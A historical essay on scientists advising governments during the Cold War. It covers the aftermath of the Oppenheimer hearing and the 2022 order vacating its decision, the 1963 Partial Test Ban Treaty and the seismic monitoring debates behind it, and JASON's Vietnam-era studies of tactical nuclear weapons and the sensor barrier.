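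The AEC then gave potential advisers another reason for caution by publishing the whole transcript in mid-June, although Gray had assured witnesses more than thirty times that their testimony was confidential. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who had drafted the charges, later wrote that Strauss released it because a bug had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that publication would ruin his image. According to the Federation of American Scientists, two members of the Joint Committee objected that the hearing should have been public if the record was going to be.

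Yet scientists did not withdraw from government, and opposing the hydrogen bomb was not enough by itself to end a career. DuBridge and Isidor Rabi, who had both opposed the bomb in 1949 and testified for Oppenheimer, continued to advise the government. In 1957 Eisenhower brought a science advisory committee into the White House, with Rabi and Bethe among its members, and scientists gained more regular access to a president than Oppenheimer had ever had.

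Unlike other dissenters, Oppenheimer also had a Communist past, had admitted to a lie, and had an enemy running the AEC. A physicist with a clean file could therefore conclude that dissent was still fairly safe. Any chilling effect was probably strongest among those who had joined left-wing groups in the 1930s, as many of that generation had, and who might reasonably decide to avoid quarrels with powerful officials.

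Nobody has a good way to measure how much the hearing discouraged other scientists from advising the government frankly, or at all. An adviser who softens a memo out of fear seldom leaves a record of the stronger version, and someone who declines to serve can say he is too busy. The new access to the White House shows that officials wanted scientific advice and that eminent scientists would give it, but not how frank they were or who stayed away. The predictions of 1954 are weak evidence too, because the people making them were defending a colleague. The one certain loss was Oppenheimer's own advice, which depended on secret information he could no longer see. He said little in public about nuclear policy afterward.

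### The order of December 2022

On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the AEC's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding." She also concluded that the AEC's political leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons, the Associated Press reported in *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022). She cited an AEC lawyer who had reviewed the case years after the decision and thought that "a substantial injustice was done to a loyal American."

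*Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022) described the process as flawed and biased and praised Oppenheimer's loyalty, which the Gray board had never disputed. But Granholm's order did not address "the substantive merits of the case." It left undecided whether the Chevalier incident justified denying him a clearance and whether a fair board would have granted one. The order also could not restore his access, because he had died in 1967.

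## The test ban in Washington and Moscow, 1955 to 1963

After Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, Lewis Strauss still ran the AEC and largely controlled what President Eisenhower heard about nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People who believe insiders can restrain a weapons program cite this treaty more than any other case. Scientists with access to secrets had urged both superpowers to stop testing, and the treaty gave these scientists part of what they wanted.

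The push for a test ban began with public alarm. In 1954 fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, drifted from the American Bravo test onto a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. That May, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that other countries saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). He liked the idea of a pause in testing but was reluctant to overrule Strauss and senior Pentagon officials, who argued that tests kept the United States ahead. Strauss also played down the danger of fallout. The Soviet Union began calling for a ban in the mid-1950s.

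### A second source of advice

In June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence visited Eisenhower and promoted a "clean" hydrogen bomb that would produce very little fallout. If more tests could lead to such a weapon, concern about fallout was a reason to keep testing. Eisenhower had few scientists around him who could question this. James Killian, the president of MIT, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian, 1986* (1986) that the only scientific advice Eisenhower was really getting came through Strauss.

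This was a slight exaggeration, because a science advisory committee already existed in a lesser office, and its members sometimes saw the president. On October 29, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Isidor Rabi came to the White House on the committee's behalf. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he told Eisenhower, with Strauss in the room, that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake.

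Rabi also had a military argument for a halt to testing. His committee believed that Soviet missile warheads would have the same flaw as early American ones. A nuclear explosion several miles away could set off a warhead too early, with only a weak blast. If the Soviets kept testing, they would almost certainly find the flaw. Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions, and by the end of the meeting Rabi said he was asking only for a study of a halt. Eisenhower told the rival groups of scientists to meet and try to resolve their differences.

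That November Eisenhower made Killian his full-time science adviser and moved the committee into the White House, as the Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Science and Technology* records. It became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which reported directly to the president until Nixon abolished it in 1973.

PSAC gave Eisenhower advice that did not pass through Strauss, but it still relied on people from the weapons program. In early 1958 Hans Bethe, a PSAC member, chaired a working group on whether the United States could monitor a test ban and what each side would lose by stopping its tests. The Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists the group's members, who came from Los Alamos, Livermore, the Air Force, the Pentagon, the AEC and the CIA. Bethe (1958) told Killian that all the members agreed with the report.

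The group expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapons by the end of 1958. It also found that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections and overflights, would make it risky for the Soviets to test anything but small weapons in secret. Strauss had treated testing as the way to stay ahead, but these findings suggested that stopping would preserve the American lead. In April PSAC went further and advised that a reliable agreement to stop testing soon after that year's test series would be greatly to the country's technical advantage.

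Teller objected that Bethe's group had not studied how a government might hide its tests. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, add that the scientists were drawn into the political question of how much cheating a country should accept, which physics cannot settle, although it can show how often a cheater might escape. Bethe's group also had data from only one fully contained underground explosion.

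After the change at the White House, Teller became the one who worried about being heard. In 1958 he told Strauss that if he wrote to the president, the staff would send the letter to Killian, and Eisenhower might never hear of it. Strauss thought Teller was probably right.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris that instruments can pick up far away. Sound also carries well through the oceans. But if a government buries a bomb deeply enough to contain the debris, other countries can detect the explosion only by its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce the same kinds of waves. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from Rainier, the 1.7-kiloton underground test of September 1957.

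In 1958 scientists had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. It relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the earth much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so when its P-wave reaches a distant station, the ground there should first move up. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, pushing the surrounding rock in some directions and pulling it in others. Some stations should therefore record a first movement downward, which an explosion would not cause.

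When the P-wave is weak, however, the ground's ordinary vibrations can hide the first movement. An inspector might then be unable to show that a small earthquake was not a bomb. A treaty meant to detect smaller explosions would need more stations and more frequent visits by inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests and asked the other two nuclear powers to do the same. Eisenhower proposed that scientists first study how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but then accepted. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, with James Fisk of PSAC leading the American delegation. The Soviets assumed a treaty would follow and the experts were there to work out the details, while the Americans thought the experts were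 there to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who had helped the Target Committee choose Japanese cities in 1945 and now led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion.

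The delegates agreed to recommend a system based on Penney's proposal. It would leave 20 to 100 tremors a year unidentified, any of which might be a bomb. The delegates did not settle who would decide when to send inspectors. The Soviets wanted each country to have a veto over inspections.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty negotiations began on October 31. Strauss, who left the AEC that summer, had protested, but Eisenhower told him the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." The three powers hurried through a last round of tests that autumn, then stopped for almost three years.

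PSAC deserves a good deal of credit for this moratorium, although Eisenhower also had diplomatic reasons for it. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had asked in April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States." Eisenhower had worried about the same thing since 1954 without acting. By August 1958, though, scientists were also telling him that the country could stop testing without losing its lead and that inspectors could police most of a halt.

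### New data and the big hole

Two months after negotiations began in Geneva, PSAC made the negotiators' task harder. Hardtack II, the last American test series before the moratorium, had included underground explosions. Air Force analysts concluded from them that scientists had overestimated the strength of Rainier's seismic signal. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if a bomb of a given power shook the ground less than expected, many more earthquakes would resemble it.

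Killian had a panel of seismologists review the analysis, and in January 1959 PSAC made the conclusions public. The Americans now told the Soviets that the Geneva system could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, four times the earlier figure. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. The Soviets suspected a trick and refused to discuss the data.

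About the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, described a way to muffle an underground test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes its surroundings and sends out strong seismic waves. If it explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to deform the rock permanently, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

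The physicist Robert Bacher told officials that hiding a ten-kiloton explosion would take an underground cavity of about a million cubic meters, or a sphere roughly 125 meters across. He doubted that the scheme was practical but could find no flaw in the theory. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, helped Latter present the idea to the Soviets in Geneva late in 1959. Bethe recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned to learn that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

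Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, briefed Eisenhower on both problems in July 1959. He said inspectors would have to look into about 1,715 tremors a year in the Soviet Union to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests."

The American estimates were badly wrong. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion was approximately zero. As the Soviets had suspected, the Air Force had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred on Soviet territory. Burr and Montford report that some Air Force scientists also had doubts, but the work was so classified that nobody found the mistake for several years. Secrecy damaged the case for restraint by keeping the error from the people most likely to correct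 it.

PSAC's scientists had little choice but to report evidence that seemed sound, even though it hurt a policy most of them favored. They also tried to improve the evidence. A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended better instruments and a large research program, and the government increased its spending on seismology many times over, from about $0.7 million a year. By 1962 the new research had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from 600 a year to 170.

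Seismologists also found a much better way to tell earthquakes from explosions than the direction of the P-wave. In 1963 researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere showed that when an earthquake and an explosion produce body waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves, which spread along the ground, are generally several times larger. By the end of the decade, this and other advances had made monitoring about as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, but the negotiations had already ended.

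### Kurchatov and Sakharov

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, had more direct access to his country's leaders than most American physicists had to theirs. Rabi, quoted in Physics Today's *Eisenhower scientists and Sputnik*, complained that Soviet scientists approached Stalin directly while nobody in the United States had access to Roosevelt or Truman. He overlooked Vannevar Bush, who did have such access, but he was right about the general difference.

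In 1957 Kurchatov asked Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, to write an article attacking the American "clean" bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion would release enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. He assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The article suited Soviet propaganda, but its reasoning also applied to Soviet bombs.

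In 1958, after the United States and Britain continued testing despite the Soviet halt, Khrushchev decided to resume. In a memoir passage reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Sakharov recalled proposing that the Soviet Union instead wait at least a year, redesign its new weapons so that the military could deploy them untested, and use computers and partial experiments in place of full explosions. Kurchatov agreed and flew to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on vacation, to ask him not to resume. Khrushchev refused. This account comes mainly from Sakharov, and Kurchatov died in 1960.

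In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of officials and scientists at the Kremlin that he would end the moratorium. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would harm international security. Khrushchev replied in front of everyone at the dinner that followed. According to sakharov.space, he said he would be "a jellyfish" and not the head of the government if he listened to people like Sakharov.

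Sakharov then helped prepare the tests, including the 50-megaton explosion of October 30, 1961, the largest in history. By his own estimate of 6,600 deaths per megaton, that bomb alone would eventually kill about 330,000 people. He obeyed partly because he still trusted Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes and spoken of peaceful coexistence with the West.

Sakharov lost more of that trust in September 1962. The two Soviet weapons laboratories had built very similar bombs, and the government planned to explode both. He thought the second test was technically pointless and tried desperately to stop it, but the officials in charge went ahead. He wept at his desk, and later called the episode "the most terrible lesson" of his life. This time he could not suppose that Khrushchev had diplomatic reasons he did not know about, because the question was entirely technical and he was among the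 best-qualified people in the country to answer it.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

American and Soviet negotiators came closest to a wider agreement in the spring of 1960. Both sides accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and on underground tests above a certain seismic magnitude. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on smaller underground tests. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to discuss these issues at a summit in Paris in May, but the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1 and the summit collapsed.

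John F. Kennedy, who succeeded Eisenhower in 1961, wanted a ban on all tests, mainly because he feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He worried most about China. The Soviets ended the testing moratorium in September 1961, and by the end of 1962 they and the Americans had exploded more than 200 weapons.

By then the argument over underground tests had become a dispute about how many inspections to allow. The Americans had asked for about 20 a year in the Soviet Union and came down to between eight and ten. Kennedy was privately willing to accept five. Khrushchev offered three in 1960, none in late 1961, and two or three at the end of 1962. At one of the Pugwash conferences, international meetings that Joseph Rotblat had helped to found, American and Soviet scientists suggested replacing foreign staff with sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed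 "black boxes." Both governments took up the idea, but the Americans would not accept the stations as a substitute for inspections.

Better seismology might have narrowed this gap by leaving fewer doubtful earthquakes for inspectors to visit, but it probably would not have been enough. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position," and better instruments could not have removed that worry. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators distrusted any agreement that the Soviets might evade.

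A ban on tests everywhere except underground avoided the problem. Each country could watch for tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors, and it did not mention monitoring. The ban would also prevent most fallout. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy offered one covering all three environments in August 1962. Khrushchev had refused to let underground testing continue, but he dropped this objection on July 2, 1963, a few weeks after a conciliatory speech by Kennedy at American University. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow on August 5.

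The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, although Teller told senators that they would be giving away "the future safety of this country." The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported it only after Kennedy promised them, among other things, an extensive program of underground tests. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report and now chaired the AEC, later called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament."

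### Testing after 1963

The price shows in the number of explosions. The periods and countries below differ, so the yearly averages are only a rough guide.

| Period | Tests | Countries | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 to 1958 | 231 in the atmosphere | US, Soviet Union, Britain | About 39 |
| 1961 to 1962 | More than 200, most in the atmosphere | US, Soviet Union | More than 100 |
| Three decades after the treaty | More than 1,500 underground | US, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | About 50 |

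The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign the treaty and continued atmospheric tests for years, China until 1980. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

The treaty's health benefit was substantial. A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Sakharov believed that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions, but he was counting deaths around the world over thousands of years.

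### How much was the scientists' doing?

The PSAC scientists had wanted to end testing, but the 1963 treaty was closer to what their opponents had proposed. In January 1959 John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC and wanted to keep testing, suggested banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until monitoring improved. Dulles rejected this as politically impossible, but four years later Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to roughly the same terms. Latter's cavity and the Air Force's earthquake estimates had helped make a wider ban look unsafe, so the scientists who opposed one influenced the treaty's content at least as much as Bethe did.

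Fallout protests better explain why there was a treaty at all. The chemist Linus Pauling and other scientists outside the weapons program warned the public about radiation, and in 1961 about 50,000 women demonstrated in American cities against testing. After the huge test series of 1961 and 1962, people worried about radioactive iodine in milk. This pressure gave both governments a reason to settle for a ban that ended fallout but little else, and it helped Kennedy win over the Senate.

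The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably affected the treaty's timing. It frightened both leaders and made them more willing to compromise, but their talks on inspections failed again in January. By the summer Khrushchev was also quarreling openly with China. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty for Kennedy, thought Khrushchev wanted to use it to isolate the Chinese, who were about to test their first bomb.

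Sakharov claimed a part in changing Khrushchev's mind. *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, by Viktor Adamskii, a physicist at Sakharov's laboratory, describes how he and his colleagues, worried about fallout, urged Soviet policymakers to accept a ban on all but underground tests. Sakharov recalled that in 1962 Adamskii reminded him of the old American proposal, and that he took it to the minister in charge of the weapons program, who passed it on to the leadership. He said he was proud of his contribution. The American Institute of Physics goes further and credits him with convincing Soviet leaders to accept the treaty.

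The timing does not support crediting Sakharov with that much influence. Khrushchev already knew about the idea of a partial ban, because Eisenhower had offered him one in 1959 and the Americans formally proposed another in August 1962. He kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. Sakharov may still have helped by showing that Soviet weapons designers could accept a treaty that confined them to underground tests. Khrushchev would have wanted to know that before he signed, and an insider could tell him with more authority than a diplomat.

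## JASON and the Vietnam War, 1959 to 1973

JASON, a new group of university physicists who advised the Pentagon part-time, studied how to detect secret nuclear tests while diplomats argued over inspections for a test ban. Its members had security clearances but kept their professorships, so they did not depend on the government for a living. From 1964 the group also worked on the war in Vietnam, which divided its members.

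### How JASON worked

Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, physicists who had consulted on weapons, organized JASON in 1959. Charles Townes helped them from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center under contract to the Pentagon. They recruited mostly young theoretical physicists from leading universities, partly because the veterans of the Manhattan Project were aging. The members included Freeman Dyson and two future Nobel laureates, Murray Gell-Mann and Steven Weinberg.

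Seymour Deitchman, a physicist on IDA's staff, described the arrangements in *An Insider's Account*. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set aside a sum for JASON each year, and IDA handled the administration. During the academic year, officials briefed the members on problems the Pentagon wanted help with. The members then chose their subjects for a summer study of about six weeks. The Pentagon had to approve the subjects and authorize the necessary briefings, but Deitchman never knew it to reject a subject.

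JASON therefore had more freedom than most official advisers, but its members still learned about the Pentagon's problems mainly from Pentagon officials.

In 1964 a JASON panel studied counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, reports that an ARPA official wanted the members' explicit approval before he circulated the panel's finished work, because he thought the subject would leave the group "vulnerable to criticism." Most of JASON's forty or so publications in 1965 and 1966 still dealt with nuclear weapons and missile defense. Only six clearly concerned Vietnam, but two later brought the group more attention than everything else it had written.

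### A study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In his memoirs, which Bridger quotes, Dyson recalled a meeting in 1966 at which a senior official suggested using a nuclear weapon now and then, "just to keep the other side guessing." Dyson was horrified. He talked to three other JASON members who had been there, Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, and they decided to study what would happen if the government followed the suggestion. Weinberg remembered the study's origin a little differently, writing in *What is JASON?* that they had heard a rumor that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons.

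The four men left ethics out on purpose. Weinberg explained that moral arguments would have cast doubt on their impartiality, and that officials would have felt just as capable of making moral judgments themselves. He also admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning," and that for ethical reasons he would not have helped if he had expected the study to favor nuclear weapons. His admission does not make the analysis wrong, since readers could check the arguments, but they could not know his condition for taking part.

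In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only strikes on military targets within the war zone, not the destruction of North Vietnam's civilian economy. They spent a combined three months on the study and called almost all their conclusions tentative. Their judgments about the main types of target were mixed.

| Target | What nuclear weapons could do | Main difficulty |
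|---|---|---|
| Troops | Stop large, concentrated formations | The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover |
| Viet Cong bases in the South | Destroy even deep tunnels | Ground patrols had to find the tunnels first, and fallout might reach Saigon or Cambodia |
| Bridges | Destroy them more surely than ordinary bombs | New guided bombs might do almost as well |
| Airfields | Quickly close the ten still in service in the North | None of importance |
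| Mountain passes and trails | Block them with fallen trees | Workers could cut new paths |

Finding troops was harder than killing them. In one American exercise, a reconnaissance plane flying at 180 knots made eight flights without spotting any targets. A slower plane found 31 percent of its targets.

Blocking trails with fallen trees had a different weakness, since "a tree can only be blown down once." Dyson and colleagues guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 men could reopen many of the routes within a month or two of a strike with several hundred large weapons. The fallen trunks would protect the reopened routes from the next strike.

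The four also worked out whether radioactive fallout could close a border. A man's total dose would depend only on the amount of fallout per mile of front, because spreading the same fallout over a deeper strip would make it thinner but also make him take longer to cross. To give a man walking at three miles an hour a dose of 40 rem, which he could take twice without noticeable effects, the United States would need a megaton of fission explosions for every 20 miles of front. It would have to repeat this every two weeks as the radiation faded. A 100-mile barrier would take 130 megatons a year, and people living 200 miles downwind would receive about 400 rem, which could kill them.

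To estimate how many nuclear weapons a long campaign would need, Dyson and colleagues started with Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, which had involved nearly 29,000 attack sorties in a year. A RAND Corporation study had equated one nuclear weapon with about 12 ordinary sorties, which gave 2,400 weapons. They rounded this up to 3,000 a year because the bombing had paused for 37 days that year. Even then, the Viet Cong could have carried supplies on foot and by bicycle.

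RAND's war games had made nuclear weapons look much more effective. In one, 208 weapons killed 140,000 troops in 30 days, but the players had marched 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days and had not let them adapt to nuclear attack. Dyson's group thought RAND's results were probably ten times too high, and that any of these games would end in stalemate if it went on for years.

### What the other side could do

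The study's strongest military argument was that if the United States used nuclear weapons first, the Soviet Union might give some to the Viet Cong, who could retaliate. The Viet Cong were scattered through the forest, while American forces depended on 14 bases containing about 70 target areas packed with men, vehicles and supplies. About 100 ten-kiloton weapons, fired from just outside the bases, would leave American fighting power "essentially annihilated."

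Dyson and colleagues thought a slower campaign with a few weapons was more likely. Porters could bring light weapons down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply network that ran through Laos, or submarines could land them on the coast. They estimated that explosions at three large bases might kill 5,000 Americans, as many casualties as the war was then causing in a year. The Army could build shelters to protect many troops and aircraft for about a tenth of what it had invested in the bases, but doing so would warn the enemy that the United States expected nuclear war.

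"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" also warned that if the Viet Cong used nuclear weapons successfully, guerrillas elsewhere would want them too, and gave the locks of the Panama Canal as an example of a target. It expected almost all of Asia to condemn an American first use and said Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. It also warned that even a limited strike could lead to general war. It concluded that the political effects "would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic."

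This verdict went beyond the technical analysis the four had promised, and they had done much less work on politics than on targets. The argument about the bases was better grounded, although it depended on Moscow being willing to give nuclear weapons to guerrillas. The study included reasons to doubt this, such as the Soviet fear that China might steal the weapons.

### Did the study change anything?

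The Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated*, a press release from the group that got the study declassified, states that senior defense officials received the findings in August and September 1966. There is little evidence that they paid much attention. At a meeting Deitchman attended around September 1, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the scientists he had already read their work and asked mainly about another project, a barrier against infiltration. Deitchman could not remember anyone mentioning nuclear weapons.

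Deitchman still thought the study had worked. He had often heard military planners say that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia Pass, on the main supply route into Laos. When he returned to a Pentagon job that autumn, he no longer heard this. He inferred that McNamara had stopped the talk or refused to consider the idea. Weinberg, who helped write the study, never learned whether it had any effect, or whether anyone had seriously planned to use nuclear weapons.

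Levi writes in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that the government shelved the nuclear option after the four physicists argued against it, though he concedes that nobody knows how seriously officials had considered it. This sequence doesn't prove that the study caused the decision, since McNamara may already have opposed nuclear use.

In *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2003) describes several occasions when officials discussed nuclear weapons. In November 1964, McNamara said he could not imagine a case for considering them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that there might be pressure to do so under some circumstances. The Joint Chiefs thought the weapons would be useful in a war with China, and in February 1965 former president Eisenhower advised Johnson to use them if China intervened. Yet Tannenwald concludes that American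 leaders never came close to using them.

The remark that alarmed Dyson probably did not reflect a plan among top officials. In a passage that Bridger quotes, Hayes and Tannenwald (2003) concluded in *Nixing Nukes in Vietnam* that the scientists were responding to loose talk by lower-level officials. Talk of using nuclear weapons continued after 1966. In February 1968, while North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marines at Khe Sanh, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked the Pacific command to examine nuclear options in case the defense failed. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger explored nuclear options again the following year.

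Tannenwald's research also casts doubt on how much JASON's main argument mattered. Bundy recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation on Vietnam's behalf played very little part, if any, in American restraint. Tannenwald's later article *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (2007) attributes that restraint partly to military and political risks, including a wider war, but gives a critical role to a taboo against nuclear weapons. The four scientists shared this moral aversion but had decided not to mention it. They may have given cautious officials a military reason for a choice those officials would have made anyway.

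### A barrier in place of bombing

JASON's other well-known Vietnam project began with scientists who wanted to reduce the bombing of North Vietnam. George Kistiakowsky, formerly Eisenhower's science adviser, opposed how Johnson was escalating the war. In early 1966 he and other Harvard and MIT professors, including Jerome Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias, formed a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. That summer, with McNamara's encouragement, they began working with JASON.

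The scientists first examined Rolling Thunder. Bridger writes that they found it had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. Chinese and Soviet aid had made up for the damage, and the scientists saw no firm basis for believing that any amount of bombing would be enough. According to a later Senate report, the study had a powerful and perhaps decisive influence on McNamara. The Joint Chiefs, who wanted heavier bombing, were not persuaded.

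The scientists proposed the barrier as an alternative. Aircraft would drop mines and sensors across the infiltration routes, mostly near the border with Laos, and other aircraft would attack whatever the sensors detected. The strip meant to stop people on foot would cover perhaps 500 square kilometers and contain two kinds of mine. Gravel mines could blow off a foot, while "button bomblets" the size of an aspirin mostly made a noise that microphones could pick up. The deadliest part of the strip would have 50,000 Gravel mines per square kilometer, and aircraft would drop more every 30 days. Microphones placed every mile along the roads would detect trucks, and strike aircraft would respond with clusters of about 600 small bombs filled with steel pellets. Each cluster covered such a wide area that the sensors did not need to be precise.

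The scientists calculated that the system would detect nearly everything moving on roads and well-used trails and destroy about three in ten targets. They expected losses on that scale to make the North Vietnamese stop coming. But they left countermeasures out of these figures and listed them separately. The North Vietnamese could send men through one at a time, move the sensors, use decoys or fire into the minefield to set off false alarms.

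Robert Ginsburgh, an Air Force officer on the National Security Council staff, complained that JASON had judged the bombing far more severely than the barrier it had proposed. He favored more bombing, but his criticism was fair. JASON had faulted military planners for underestimating North Vietnam's ability to adapt, and then it published estimates of the barrier's success that assumed no adaptation. The scientists were franker in conversation. Deitchman remembered telling McNamara that the barrier had about one chance in twenty of working, but McNamara decided in September 1966 to try it.

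Dyson refused to join. He thought it morally better to defend a frontier than to "ravage and batter a whole country," but he also thought a defensive strategy could not justify a war that had been wrong from the beginning.

Kistiakowsky had doubts too. Before agreeing to serve as the project's senior adviser, he asked McNamara whether the barrier would be used to end the bombing. McNamara promised to try to use it that way if it succeeded. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, suspected that this was the scientists' aim and called it "completely unrealistic thinking."

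By July 1967, with testing under way, Kistiakowsky wanted the government to stop the bombing without waiting for better results. He wrote that someone would have to assert convincingly that the barrier worked "without really knowing that this is so." He hoped that merely describing the barrier would deter Hanoi. Others in the administration thought the claim would not be credible unless the barrier worked first. Bridger quotes Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised Johnson, making this argument.

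### What the military built

The military built parts of the barrier but did not use it as Kistiakowsky had intended. Marines began a line of strongpoints just south of the border between North and South Vietnam but never finished it. In Laos, aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer center in Thailand, which directed air strikes. This operation, code-named Igloo White, cost about $1 billion a year by the usual estimate.

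The sensors had an early trial at Khe Sanh, where an artillery officer who had visited the scientists in California knew how to use the devices to find North Vietnamese troops. Deitchman, who had carried messages about the barrier from McNamara to Westmoreland, believed that the sensors did much to end the siege. If so, they helped the Marines by making bombardment more accurate, whereas the scientists had hoped that the barrier would frighten people away and kill very few.

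The Air Force claimed to have destroyed tens of thousands of trucks in Laos, but intelligence analysts heavily discounted the figures. The barrier did not stop infiltration, and in the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the South with tanks and heavy artillery.

The barrier also failed to replace the bombing in the way the scientists had wanted. Johnson restricted the bombing of the North in March 1968 and halted it that November, mainly to start peace talks and keep them going. The Air Force then shifted many of its strikes to Laos, where the sensors supplied targets. Nixon resumed heavy bombing of the North in 1972.

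Kistiakowsky had relied on McNamara's personal assurance, but McNamara left the Pentagon in February 1968. The assurance was weak even while he was in office, because he had offered only to make an effort, and only if the barrier succeeded. The scientists had no control over the sensors once the military had them. Kistiakowsky resigned quietly. According to Bridger, he was devastated to see commanders use his work to promote the outcomes he had hoped to prevent.

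### Exposure and protest

The public learned of the barrier study in June 1971, when newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, had leaked. The published volumes summarized the study's conclusions and linked JASON to it. Antiwar scientists and students could now connect professors they knew to mines and cluster bombs.

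In the spring of 1972 protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several JASON members taught. That June, demonstrators at the Collège de France in Paris kept Gell-Mann from lecturing. Some critics demanded that members resign from JASON or publicly renounce its war work. They argued that eminent scientists, whatever their private opinions, made the war more effective and more respectable, and that secret military advice had no place in a university.

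Secrecy made it hard for members to reply. The nuclear study's title and its authors' names had become known soon after its distribution, and some people assumed that JASON had been planning nuclear attacks. Weinberg could not tell them that he had argued against such attacks, because the text remained classified until 2002. The same suspicion had arisen in February 1968, when four nuclear scientists traveled to Vietnam to work on the barrier. According to Tannenwald's 2007 article, rumors that they were preparing for the use of nuclear weapons helped prompt a congressional inquiry.

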